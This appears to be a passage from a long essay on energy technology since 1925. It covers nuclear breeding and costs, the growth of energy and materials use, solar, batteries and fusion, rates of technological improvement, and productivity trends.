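Breeding would use the other 99.3 per cent. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction. A reactor that makes more plutonium than it burns can in principle consume all the uranium, about 140 times as much as the uranium-235 alone. This needs fast neutrons, and since water slows neutrons down, designers use liquid metals such as sodium as the coolant. The first electricity from fission came from a breeder, Experimental Breeder Reactor-I in Idaho,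 which generated enough for four 200-watt bulbs in 1951 (Physics World). Yet in 2013 Pioro listed only one fast reactor in operation for power, the Russian BN-600.

Whether fission is a large or small energy source depends almost entirely on breeding. Known uranium resources are about eight million tonnes. If today's kind of reactor had to supply all the energy humanity used in 2008, nearly 15 trillion watts, it would need about a million tonnes a year and exhaust them in eight years. If breeders split every atom, the same uranium would last more than a thousand years, and seawater contains several hundred times more, though very thinly spread. An essay on Resilience calls fuel supply a fundamental problem of nuclear energy, which is true of today's kind of reactor but mostly not of breeders.

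### Why nuclear power did not become cheap

Such concentrated fuel did not make electricity very cheap, because fuel was never the main expense. Writing in the early 2020s, Vernon puts the operating cost of an American nuclear plant at $28 to $30 per megawatt-hour, of which a third is fuel and most of the rest is staff and maintenance. The reactor itself accounts for only about a quarter of the construction cost. The rest goes on heat exchangers, pumps, cooling towers, turbines, generators and similar equipment, which has little room to get cheaper because manufacturers have been improving it for a century or more. Vernon calls this the heat engine problem and applies it to most fusion designs as well.

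By a rough calculation from his figures, a plant that cost $2,000 per kilowatt to build, the lowest any country achieves, and as little to run as a coal plant would need about $54 per megawatt-hour to break even: $34 for construction and $20 for operation. Free uranium would save about $10 of that, and a free reactor about $8. The plant would still need about $35, while wholesale power in the largest American market averaged about $25 in 2019 and 2020. Gas was cheap in those years, and rivals have become more expensive since. Davidson and Webber report that gas turbine prices are heading for nearly three times their 2019 level by 2027, as orders for data centres pile up. But whatever the market price, on these numbers even a perfect, free heat source would cut the break-even price of nuclear electricity by only about a third.

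But plants with the same steam cycle have cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt in some programmes and $8,000 to $12,000 in others, so most of the variation must come from how countries build. Vernon attributes South Korea's low costs to standard designs, plants built in pairs, experienced crews and steady regulators. American builders had lost that experience by the time they built two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Regulators there found over 600 places where cables for separate safety systems ran too close together, a fault the rules had covered since a candle started a cable fire at an Alabama plant in the 1970s. The first reactor came seven years late, and the pair cost more than $30 billion, according to a16z, an investment firm. Delays also increase interest costs. Vernon estimates that interest adds 12 per cent to the cost of a plant built in five years at a 5 per cent rate, and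 more than doubles the cost of one built in ten years at 15 per cent.

Nintil reviews a dispute among economists about the long-run trend in nuclear construction costs. Jessica Lovering and her colleagues found that costs rose in the United States but fell steadily in South Korea. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that the comparison left out interest and relied on unaudited figures from the Korean operator. Lovering's group replied that they had checked the figures against other official sources, and that leaving out interest shows the trend within a country more clearly. Even if they are right, South Korea shows that good management can bring the cost of a nuclear plant down to about $2,000 per kilowatt. It has not shown a way to go much below that, largely because of the price of the steam plant.

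### How well the comparison holds

"A steam engine with a new source of heat" correctly describes how a nuclear plant converts energy. If anything, it overstates the reactor's performance, since reactor steam is cooler than the steam Chicago's power stations used in the 1920s. But, as with the jet engine, the description covers much more than the critics intend. Coal, biomass, geothermal, solar thermal and nuclear plants all use steam turbines, so the reasoning that makes the reactor an old technology also makes solar thermal and geothermal plants the same technology as a coal plant. Grouping them this way is useful for understanding efficiency, because Carnot's formula depends on two temperatures and not on the source of the heat. It explains why the geothermal plant at Larderello, with steam at 250 °C, is only 16 per cent efficient. But the grouping is useless for working out how much fuel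 a plant needs, how long the fuel will last, what the plant emits or where it can be built.

Stagnationists reply that households notice the price of their electricity, not whether it comes from uranium or coal. By that measure, nuclear power changed little, because its one great advantage, needing very little fuel, reduced only the smallest cost. I think they are largely right about living standards over the past seventy years. They are wrong about submarine crews, and would be wrong about anyone living far from both coal and strong sunlight.

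The steam side of a nuclear plant is much closer to its physical limit than the uranium side. It already gets about 70 per cent of the electricity its temperatures allow, and even a perfect converter would only triple the electricity from each fission. Today's reactors split about 0.6 per cent of the uranium mined for them, which leaves room for a gain of more than a hundredfold through breeding, a method engineers first demonstrated in the 1950s. The obstacle has been cost, because fresh uranium is too cheap for the fuel savings to pay for a more complicated reactor, and a breeder still needs a turbine hall.

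## Energy and materials in 1925 and now

Nuclear reactors supplied only about 5 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, so whether the material basis of civilisation has changed since 1925 depends mostly on other changes. The world now has about four times as many people as in 1925, and uses about ten times as much energy, 160 times as much electricity and 65 times as much cement.

### A century of growth

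No single set of statistics covers both dates. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* gives world totals by fuel for 1920 and 1930, and the 1925 column below uses their midpoint, which includes firewood. For 2025, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) counts 600 exajoules of traded energy. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, about the heat from burning 24 million tonnes of oil. That total excludes the firewood, charcoal and dung that many poor households still cook with. The Encyclopédie gives 46 exajoules for all biomass in 2000, and the Energy Institute already counts some of that as modern fuel, so the table adds roughly 40 exajoules for the rest.

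The 1925 electricity figure is an estimate. According to Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*, demand in 1919 was 1/300 of demand in 2025. That makes it about 105 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours), and it was growing fast. The materials outputs are rounded, and those for 1925 could be wrong by a fifth or more.

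| | About 1925 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.0 billion | 8.2 billion | 4 times |
| Primary energy, with firewood | 64 EJ | about 640 EJ | 10 times |
| Primary energy per head | 32 GJ | 78 GJ | 2.4 times |
| Firewood and other traditional biomass | 38% | 6% | |
| Coal | 50% | 26% | |
| Oil | 10% | 31% | |
| Natural gas | 2% | 24% | |
| Nuclear | none | 5% | |
| Hydro, wind, solar and other modern renewables | 0.5% | 8% | |
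| Electricity | about 200 TWh | about 31,800 TWh | 160 times |
| Electricity per head | 100 kWh | 3,900 kWh | 39 times |
| Ammonia | under 1 million tonnes | about 185 million tonnes | hundreds of times |
| Steel | about 90 million tonnes | about 1,850 million tonnes | 20 times |
| Cement | about 60 million tonnes | about 4,000 million tonnes | 65 times |
| Plastics | under 0.1 million tonnes | over 400 million tonnes | thousands of times |

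(EJ = exajoules; GJ = gigajoules, or billions of joules. The percentages are shares of primary energy with firewood included.)

The tenfold growth in energy use is the product of a fourfold growth in population and a 2.4-fold growth in use per head. If everyone alive today used energy at the 1925 rate, the world would need about 265 exajoules a year instead of 640. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, population accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase and use per head for about 40 per cent. If only traded fuels are counted, the split is nearly even, because much of the rise in coal, oil and gas use per head replaced wood, which that count leaves out.

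Energy use per head grew very unevenly. By the Encyclopédie's totals, the average person used about 36 gigajoules in 1950 and 59 in 1970, so about half of the past century's increase came in those twenty years. This fits Gordon's and Crawford's view that the slowdown began around 1970 much better than it fits a standstill since 1925.

New fuels mostly added to the old ones. Coal's share of total energy use has halved since 1925, but people burn five times as much of it. Coal, oil and gas all reached record highs in 2025, as did nuclear, hydro, wind and solar. Since 1925, the fossil share of energy use has risen from 62 to 81 per cent if firewood is counted, but fallen from 99 to 86.2 per cent among traded fuels alone.

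### Counting heat and counting electricity

The figure of 86.2 per cent overstates fossil fuels' share of useful work. The Energy Institute counts coal, oil and gas by the heat they contain, most of which is wasted. It counts wind and solar power by the electricity they deliver, but nuclear power by the heat of the reactor. Reactors and solar panels produced nearly the same amount of electricity in 2025, yet reactors contribute 31 exajoules to the total and panels about 10.

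Useful energy is the part of a fuel's energy that does what people want, such as moving a car, warming a room or lighting a street. Only about a third of the world's primary energy becomes useful energy. The rest escapes through chimneys, cooling towers, exhaust pipes and radiators, or is lost in refining and transmission. Transport is the extreme case in Evans and Nam (2026), *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. Of the 105 units of energy that go into transport, almost all of them oil, only 20 end up moving people or goods. According to the Energy Institute, a petrol car makes use of 12 to 30 per cent of the energy in its fuel, and a typical electric car 77 per cent of the electricity it takes.

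The Energy Institute used to correct for this by counting each unit of wind or solar electricity as the fossil fuel a power station would have burned to make it, but it dropped the method in 2025. At the 41 per cent average efficiency of thermal power stations, restoring the correction for hydro, wind and solar adds about 52 exajoules to primary energy and lowers the fossil share from 86 to 79 per cent. Wind and solar supply 3.3 per cent of traded primary energy. If three-quarters of their output ends up as useful energy, they supply about 7 per cent of all useful energy.

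The correction is therefore real but limited. It is large where electricity replaces an engine. It is also large where a heat pump replaces a boiler, because a heat pump moves warmth from outdoors and can deliver several times the energy it takes in. It is much smaller where industry burns fuel to reach very high temperatures, as in a cement kiln, because electric heating has no threefold advantage there.

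The same distinction affects the comparison with 1925, when machines wasted more. *The rise and stall of world electricity efficiency* (Pinto, Henriques and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 6 per cent of the work available in primary energy reached the world's power lines in 1900, 39 per cent in 1980 and 43 per cent in 2017. So the useful work that people get from energy has grown more than tenfold since 1925. The paper also finds that the efficiency of the next step, from the power line to the final use, stayed at about 48 per cent. Motors and lamps improved, but people used a growing share of electricity for inefficient jobs such as cooling and low-temperature heating.

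### How a solar cell makes electricity

The usual solar cell is a thin slice of silicon crystal.

1. Each silicon atom has four outer electrons, which hold it to its neighbours. Manufacturers add a trace of phosphorus, which has five outer electrons, to one face of the slice, and a trace of boron, which has three, to the rest.
2. Where the two regions meet, some of the spare electrons from the phosphorus side cross over to the boron side. They leave positive charge behind them and bring negative charge with them, which creates a permanent electric field across the boundary.
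3. Light arrives in packets called photons. A photon with more than about 1.1 electronvolts of energy can knock an electron loose from its bond, and the gap it leaves, called a hole, can also move through the crystal.
4. The field pushes the loose electron towards the phosphorus side and the hole towards the boron side. Metal contacts on the two faces let the electrons return through an outside circuit, and on the way they do work. One cell gives about 0.6 volts, so manufacturers connect dozens in a row.

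A silicon solar cell can convert at most about a third of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Photons with too little energy pass through without freeing an electron, and those with more than enough lose the excess as heat. The Carnot limit does not apply because the cell is not a heat engine.

Selenium cells had been turning light into electricity since the 1880s, but they converted only about 1 per cent of it. In 1925 nobody could explain in detail how they worked, because physicists did not develop the theory of electrons in crystals until around 1930. The silicon cell that Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1954 converted about 6 per cent, and good commercial panels now convert more than 22 per cent.

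For decades, solar cells were too expensive for almost anything except remote equipment and satellites, which began to carry them in 1958. Prices fell as production grew, helped by research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, German subsidies from 2000 and then Chinese factories. Even so, solar cells took 61 years to reach about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, producing 256 TWh in 2015. By 2025 they produced 2,778 TWh, or nearly 9 per cent, according to the *Global Electricity Review 2026* from Ember, an energy think tank. Solar output grew by 636 TWh in 2025, equal to three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand.

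Solar power can also spread without a national plan, since a household can buy a few panels. In Pakistan, according to the Energy Institute, solar went from 3 to 22 per cent of electricity in four years, after power prices rose in 2022 and panels became cheap. Earlier power technologies such as the steam turbine could not spread this way because they were too large for a household. But solar still supplies less than 2 per cent of total primary energy.

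### Has solar overtaken nuclear power?

Sources disagree on whether solar power passed nuclear power in 2025 or would do so in 2026. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, by the nuclear consultant Mycle Schneider and his colleagues, puts the change in 2025, with 2,783 TWh from solar and 2,703 TWh from nuclear (Janzing 2026, in the German newspaper *taz*). Ember expected it in 2026 because its total for nuclear was higher, at 2,812 TWh (reported by Lempriere).

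The two solar totals differ by only 5 TWh, so the disagreement is about nuclear output. Schneider is a critic of nuclear power, but his figure is almost the same as the 2,702 TWh in the industry association's report, World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, counted 2,850 TWh. The most likely explanation is that the lower figures are net and the higher ones gross. A nuclear station uses about 4 or 5 per cent of its output to run pumps and other equipment, which is about the size of the gap.

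The question will soon be settled, because solar output grows each year by several times the amount in dispute. *Solar surpasses nuclear power globally for first time* (Bellini, 2026) reports that either wind alone or solar alone generated more electricity than the world's nuclear reactors in every month from March 2025 to June 2026.

### Wind, batteries and the remaining heat engines

Wind turbines are a much older idea than solar panels, and in 2025 they produced almost as much electricity, about 2,700 TWh. Inventors connected windmills to generators in the 1880s, and by 1920 the German physicist Albert Betz had shown that no rotor can take more than 59 per cent of the energy in the wind that passes through it. An engineer of 1925 would recognise modern wind turbines but would be surprised by their size and by the share of electricity they provide.

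Batteries matter because wind and sun are not available on demand. Rechargeable batteries store energy through reversible chemical reactions, a principle already in use in 1925, when drivers started their cars with lead batteries. The lithium-ion batteries that now dominate have been on sale since 1991, but only recently have batteries become cheap enough to use on the scale of a power grid. Lempriere gives the 2025 price of battery packs for storing grid electricity as $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, 45 per cent less than a year before. The world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours that year, which Ember calculates is enough to move 14 per cent of the year's new solar generation from midday to other hours.

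Shifting electricity by a few hours does not make up for lower solar output in winter. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) notes that solar energy is about twice as abundant in summer as in winter, and lists the cost of backup power stations among the drawbacks of relying heavily on renewables. It also explains that energy systems change slowly because power stations, pipelines and vehicles last for decades and have to work together. In addition, a new source supplies the same kilowatt-hours as the old ones, so it has to be better or cheaper to win customers.

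Heat engines still generate about 69 per cent of the world's electricity. In 1925 their share was probably lower, because hydroelectric dams supplied about two-fifths. For most of the century, coal, gas and nuclear stations grew faster than dams, and by the 2000s heat engines generated over 80 per cent. Steam turbines dominated electricity generation in the twentieth century, but solar and wind were already reducing the share from heat engines in the 2010s.

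### Fusion

Fusion joins light nuclei, whereas fission splits heavy ones. Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because these fuse at the lowest temperature, which is still above 100 million °C. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so a kilogram of fuel yields about four times as much energy as in fission.

Experimenters have produced fusion energy many times, but no fusion machine has yet sent electricity to a grid. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity. ITER, an international machine under construction in France, should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not turn that heat into electricity.

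Whether fusion would end our reliance on steam depends on the fuel. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy. Neutrons have no electric charge, so magnetic fields cannot slow them down and turn their motion into current. Instead, they heat a thick blanket of material around the reactor, and a heat engine turns that heat into electricity. This applies whether magnets confine the fuel or lasers compress it. Most designs use a steam turbine, though some use one driven by carbon dioxide or helium. The plant would still need the turbines and condensers that keep nuclear electricity from becoming cheap.

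Other fuels release most of their energy in charged particles. The American company Helion wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3 and generate electricity directly, as the hot gas expands against a magnetic field and drives a current in the coils. TAE, also American, has worked on fusing hydrogen with boron. Both reactions need much higher temperatures than fusing deuterium with tritium. Helium-3 is very scarce on Earth, so Helion would have to make it by fusing deuterium, which also produces some neutrons. These designs would be new both as energy sources and as ways of converting energy, but they are the furthest from working.

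### Ammonia, steel, cement and plastic

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants cannot split. Fritz Haber's process, which Carl Bosch scaled up for industry, passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400–500 °C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, and some of the gas combines into ammonia. Most of the hydrogen comes from natural gas. Fertiliser makers still use the same reaction, so the principle has not changed since 1913.

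Ammonia is usually estimated to feed about half of humanity. Agronomists reach this figure by comparing harvests with and without nitrogen fertiliser, mainly in long-running field trials, and calculating how many people the smaller harvest could feed on present diets. Smil put the share at about 40 per cent around 2000, and later estimates are closer to half. Without the fertiliser, people could make up part of the loss by eating less meat and wasting less food.

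Steel and cement are closer to what the stagnationists describe. In 1925, steelmakers mostly refined iron in open hearths, which took many hours per batch. Since the 1950s they have blown oxygen through the iron instead, which takes under an hour, and they also melt scrap in electric furnaces. But most new iron still comes from ore and coke in a blast furnace, and cement still starts as limestone and clay heated to about 1,450 °C in a rotating kiln. Since 1925, annual output per person has grown from about 45 to 225 kilograms for steel and from about 30 to nearly 500 kilograms for cement.

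Plastics are the exception. The celluloid and Bakelite of 1925 were minor products, and polyethylene, polypropylene and most of the other plastics now in use came later. Smil's view that plastics are older science put to commercial use may be a fair description of the chemists' work, but it does little to account for a material whose output has grown by a factor of thousands.

*Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass* (Elhacham et al., *Nature*, 2020) estimates that everything people have made that is still in use, mainly concrete, gravel, bricks, asphalt and metals, weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, which is about the dry weight of all living things. In 1900 it was about 3 per cent of that weight. The paper finds that human-made mass had been doubling roughly every twenty years and overtook the mass of living things in 2020, give or take six years.

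Greer, who cites the study on The Scholar's Stage, notes that most of this mass consists of materials from Smil's great age of invention. But even if human-made mass had doubled between 1900 and 1925, well over nine-tenths of today's total would date from after 1925. Living matter is mostly water, and counting that water would put the crossover some years later. Weight is also a crude guide to what a civilisation can do, because a tonne of gravel under a road counts the same as a tonne of turbine blades.

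### The Henry Adams curve

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall makes the best-known argument that energy went wrong after 1970. He describes a trend, which he calls the Henry Adams curve, in which the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7 per cent a year for some three hundred years. At that rate energy doubles every ten years, as Adams found coal output did. Hall attributes roughly 3 percentage points of this growth to population, 2 to more efficient machines and 2 to greater energy use per person. In the United States, growth in energy use per person stopped in the 1970s. Had it continued, Americans would now use nearly three times as much energy per head as they did then. Instead they use less, and part of the decline was a fall from 281 gigajoules in 2015 to 270 in 2025.

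Hall blames a change of culture. Bayesian Investor's *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), a review of the book, summarises his explanation as "ergophobia", a fear of using energy. Hall argues that environmentalists came to treat energy use as a wrong in itself, regulators made nuclear power expensive, and lawsuits crippled the makers of small aircraft. His most interesting evidence is that mid-century science-fiction writers were about right on technologies that need little energy, but the more energy a technology needed, the further reality fell short of their predictions. The reviewer found this convincing as a description, but doubted that environmentalists were the main cause, and suspected special interests and a general loss of trust.

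There are at least three other explanations. The first is **efficiency**, which high prices encouraged. By 1980, crude oil cost ten times as much as at the start of the 1970s, after inflation. According to the Energy Institute, world oil use grew by 7.8 per cent a year before 1973 and by 2.2 per cent a year between the two price shocks. Energy use per unit of world output fell by 3.3 per cent in 1980, still the largest fall in any year since the record began in 1965. High energy prices would have made the predictions of heavy energy use wrong even without any change of culture. Efficiency also kept improving afterwards, and a new American refrigerator uses about a quarter of the electricity of one from the early 1970s.

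**Saturation** means that people have enough. A family heats one house, and a driver can drive only one car at a time. The 1990s offer a rough test because oil was cheap again, yet energy use per head in the United States and Canada rose only about 6 per cent, by the Encyclopédie's figures. But countries level off at very different points. Americans use more than twice as much energy per head as people in the European Union, and China's use of petrol and diesel per head has stopped growing at a sixth of the American level.

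**Offshoring** is too small to explain why American energy use is so far below Hall's trend. Americans import steel and appliances they used to make, so other countries burn the fuel. But estimates that include the emissions from making imported goods raise the American total by only about a tenth, and Hall's trend is nearly three times actual energy use.

The curve is also less regular than Hall's account suggests, mostly because of firewood. Americans burned enormous amounts of wood in the nineteenth century, and the Encyclopédie includes it. By its figures, energy use per head in North America was about 3.2 tonnes of oil equivalent in 1850 and 2.9 in 1900, so it barely changed while Americans built most of their railways and their first power stations. From 1900 to 1970, it grew by about 1.3 per cent a year if wood is included, compared with steady growth of nearly 2 per cent, Hall's rate,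 if wood is left out. Energy use per head was therefore flat during an earlier period of rapid technological change, so the flat stretch since the 1970s does not by itself prove stagnation.

Efficiency and prices explain the timing best, and saturation helps explain why energy use did not rebound when prices fell. Hall is probably right about nuclear power and small aircraft, but wrong to treat them as the whole explanation. The American plateau is not a technical limit, and for forecasts of what a civilisation could do, that matters more than its causes. Icelanders use about 745 gigajoules per head, nearly three times as much as Americans, largely because cheap power from rivers and volcanic heat attracts aluminium smelters. In China, energy use per head rose by 35 per cent between 2015 and 2025 and is now almost level with the European Union's. Consumption still rises where energy is cheap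 and people have a use for it, and the machines to supply that energy already exist.

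## How fast energy technology improves, and whether progress has slowed

Most of those machines are far better than their counterparts of 1925, and researchers have measured how fast they improved. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Smil gives rates of improvement for computer chips and other technologies. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled in a year. The pace later settled at a doubling about every 18 months, which Smil expresses as growth of 46 per cent a year. He thinks this success has led people to wrongly expect cars, aircraft and power stations to improve as fast.

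| What improved | Period | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% |
| The same, if combined-cycle plants count as the successors | 20th century | 1.8% |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |
| American maize yields | since 1950 | 2% |
| Fuel economy of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
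| Speed of travel between continents | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Components on a chip | since the 1960s | 46% |

Most energy, material and transport technologies, Smil concludes, improve by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. A technology that improves by a fraction r every year is (1 + r)ᵗ times better after t years. At 1.5 per cent that gives a factor of 4.4 in a century, and at 3 per cent a factor of 19. A doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 100 in ten years. (Smil's 46 per cent is a continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next, the growth is 59 per cent.)

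Slow improvement can still add up to a large gain, though. A power station that is 4.4 times as efficient burns less than a quarter of the coal for the same electricity. The only item in Smil's list that has stagnated is travel speed, which has hardly changed since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

### Energy compared with information

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) tested whether the gap between chips and machines is recent. They recorded the best-performing device at each time for three functions (storing, transporting and transforming energy), because any single device eventually levels off. Each measure divides something users want more of by something they want less of, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Most of the series run from the 1880s to the early 2000s, and an exponential curve fitted them much better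 than a straight line. Koh and Magee had already done the same for information technology, so they could compare the two.

| Function | Energy | Rate a year | Information | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Energy per kilogram | 2.8% | | |
| | Energy per litre | 3.7% | Data per unit of volume | 20.8% |
| | Energy per dollar | 3.1% | Data per unit of volume and dollar | 26.2% |
| Transport | Power times distance | 13.2% | Bandwidth | 18.9% |
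| | The same, per dollar | 4.3% | Bandwidth per cable length and dollar | 19.1% |
| Transformation | Power per kilogram | 5.3% | | |
| | Power per litre | 4.6% | Calculations per second | 36.8% |
| | Power per dollar | 6.4% | The same, per dollar | 30.9% |

The 13.2 per cent for power lines is an outlier because it measures the power a line carries multiplied by the distance, so it mostly reflects higher voltages and bigger lines. Per dollar, the rate was 4.3 per cent. Excluding the 13.2 per cent figure, energy technology improved by about 3 to 6 per cent a year, somewhat faster than Smil's range. The difference comes largely from the choice of measure. For the efficiency of heat engines, Koh and Magee found 1.3 per cent a year, which is close to Smil's figure for steam turbines.

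One popular explanation for the gap is that energy technology is old and close to its limits, whereas information technology is young. Koh and Magee reject it because information technology was already improving faster in the nineteenth century, when telegraph lines were new. They prefer an explanation based on modularity, meaning how far engineers can improve one part of a system without redesigning the others. Signals in a chip carry so little power that designers can mostly ignore what one component does to the next. The parts of an engine pass large amounts of power to each other, so each has to match its neighbour or energy escapes as heat and vibration. Anyone who raises the temperature in a turbine must also change the blades, the seals and the cooling, which makes each improvement take longer, however many engineers work on it. Koh and Magee allow that differences in demand might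 also explain part of the gap.

Koh and Magee also conclude that the past 150 years show no long standstills, but their data contain one apparent exception. The power that engines deliver per dollar grew by 6.4 per cent a year on average from 1896 to 2002, but it grew very little in the last sixty of those years. They suggest that manufacturers spent the money on better fuel economy, less noise and cleaner exhausts, which the measure does not include. They may be right, but a smooth average over a century can still hide decades of little progress.

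### Rates since the mechanical clock

The engineer John Lienhard had looked further back. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected fourteen technologies, the oldest of which was the mechanical clock. He took thirty years as an inventor's working life and asked by what factor, n, a technology's quality Q rises in that time:

Q = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

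Here Q₀ is the quality in the starting year t₀. He left out size, such as the height of buildings, because he doubted that engineers pursue it for its own sake.

For clocks, n was 1.95, as their error fell from perhaps half an hour a day in the fourteenth century to about 0.015 seconds a day in 1904. It was 1.86 for the speed of land vehicles and 2.5 for the efficiency of steam engines between 1742 and 1850. These factors correspond to improvements of 2.3, 2.1 and 3.1 per cent a year, so rates like those Smil gives go back centuries. An inventor could expect the quality of a technology to roughly double during a career.

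Technologies that began after the 1830s improved faster. Aircraft speed rose tenfold in a working life, and the altitude reached by liquid-fuelled rockets rose at a rate of 807-fold per working life. Lienhard found that each technology kept improving at its initial rate, but that later technologies started at higher rates. The curve he fitted to this pattern implied that a device invented in 1979 should become 2.7 times better every eight months.

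Lienhard's curve implies that the lithium-ion battery, on sale since 1991, should have improved 2.7-fold about every six months. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik reconstructed its price history in 2021 and found that the price per unit of storage fell by about 13 per cent a year. At that rate, a 2.7-fold improvement takes about seven years. The most likely reason the curve failed is that Lienhard's later technologies included radio, computers and printed circuits, while his earlier ones included no electronics. Koh and Magee's results suggest that the kind of technology matters more than when it was invented.

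### Solar cells and batteries

Even so, 13 per cent a year is several times faster than energy technology usually improves. Battery packs of all kinds cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010, adjusted for inflation, and about $110 in 2025. Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and about 25 cents in 2024, a fall of about 12 per cent a year.

The efficiency of solar cells has improved by about 1.8 per cent a year since 1954, an ordinary pace that matches Smil's figure for power stations. The larger gains came from manufacturing. Each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled, their price has fallen by about 20 per cent, and the total has doubled many times because it started so small. Koh and Magee did not include solar cells, but their account of modularity fits them well, because a factory makes millions of identical panels and a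 better cell can go into the same frame.

Experts have underestimated this kind of progress. Koh and Magee noted that no battery had beaten the lead-acid type on energy stored per dollar up to 2005, and they saw no trend suggesting that one would. Lithium-ion packs are now about as cheap and survive many more charges. *Four Technologies and a Conundrum*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2013, calculated that steam turbines, gas turbines, petrol engines and diesel engines together handled 65.4 per cent of American energy use in 2010. It pointed out that all four date from 1930 or earlier and that the first solar cell dates from 1883. It therefore called it naive to hope that a new technology would suddenly solve the problem of greenhouse gases. The dates are correct, but the solar cell's age has not stopped the price of solar panels from falling by nearly 90 per cent since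 2010.

Solar costs cannot keep falling at the same rate for ever. A large solar farm cost about $700 per kilowatt in 2024, and the panels made up perhaps a third of that, so even free panels would cut the total by only about a third. The rest goes on frames, cables, land and labour, whose costs fall more slowly.

### When a flat curve means success

A machine that starts at 10 per cent efficiency and improves by 1.5 per cent a year reaches 44 per cent after a century. A second century at the same rate would take it past 100 per cent, which is impossible. Efficiency must eventually level off, which is called saturation, and in heat engines it must do so below the Carnot limit. The faster engineers improve a machine, the sooner this happens. The efficiency of large power-station generators has levelled off because they already turn about 99 per cent of the turbine's mechanical energy into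 electricity.

Steelmaking can still become more energy-efficient. According to Smil, making a tonne of steel took about 50 gigajoules in 1950 and under 20 in 2010. The theoretical minimum for turning ore into liquid steel is a little under 10. If energy use per tonne kept falling by 1.7 per cent a year, it would reach that minimum around the middle of this century.

When one design of an energy technology reaches its limit, another can still improve on it. In 1979 Lienhard wrote that human ingenuity could never again significantly improve the efficiency of steam power. He classed it as "complete", meaning that further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely. He was nearly right about steam alone, since the efficiency of coal plants had already levelled off, but combined-cycle plants have become much more efficient than these. Koh and Magee saw the same pattern in power lines,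 where alternating current was levelling off while high-voltage direct current continued the overall trend.

Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason. Faster ones are physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and few people would pay the fare. Manufacturers worked on reducing fuel use instead. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that the average new airliner of 2014 burned about 45 per cent less fuel than its 1968 counterpart. That is a fall of 1.3 per cent a year, during a period when speeds stagnated.

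A flat curve is good evidence of slowing only if the technology is far below its limit and engineers were still trying to improve the quality being measured. Few energy series meet both conditions. Engine power per dollar might, if work on fuel economy and cleaner exhaust does not explain the whole pause.

### Output per hour since 1920

Economists usually look for stagnation in whole economies, using labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of economic growth left over after allowing for longer hours, better education and more machinery. Economists often treat it as a rough measure of technological progress, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changes output, such as better management.

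Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) has the best-known long series on American productivity. Output per hour grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 per cent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Growth in total factor productivity fell more sharply, from 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.6 per cent between 1970 and 1994. It rose to 1.0 per cent in the decade to 2004, when firms were adopting the internet, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the decade to 2014. These figures are the strongest evidence that something slowed around 1970.

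American productivity growth has picked up since Gordon wrote. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour, outside farming and government, grew 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 2.3 per cent a year since 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent. Growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 per cent, revised from the 2.1 per cent reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). On this measure, which differs slightly from Gordon's, growth is back at its post-war average but below its 1920–1970 pace.

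It is too early to credit artificial intelligence with the recent improvement in productivity. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, finds that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI.

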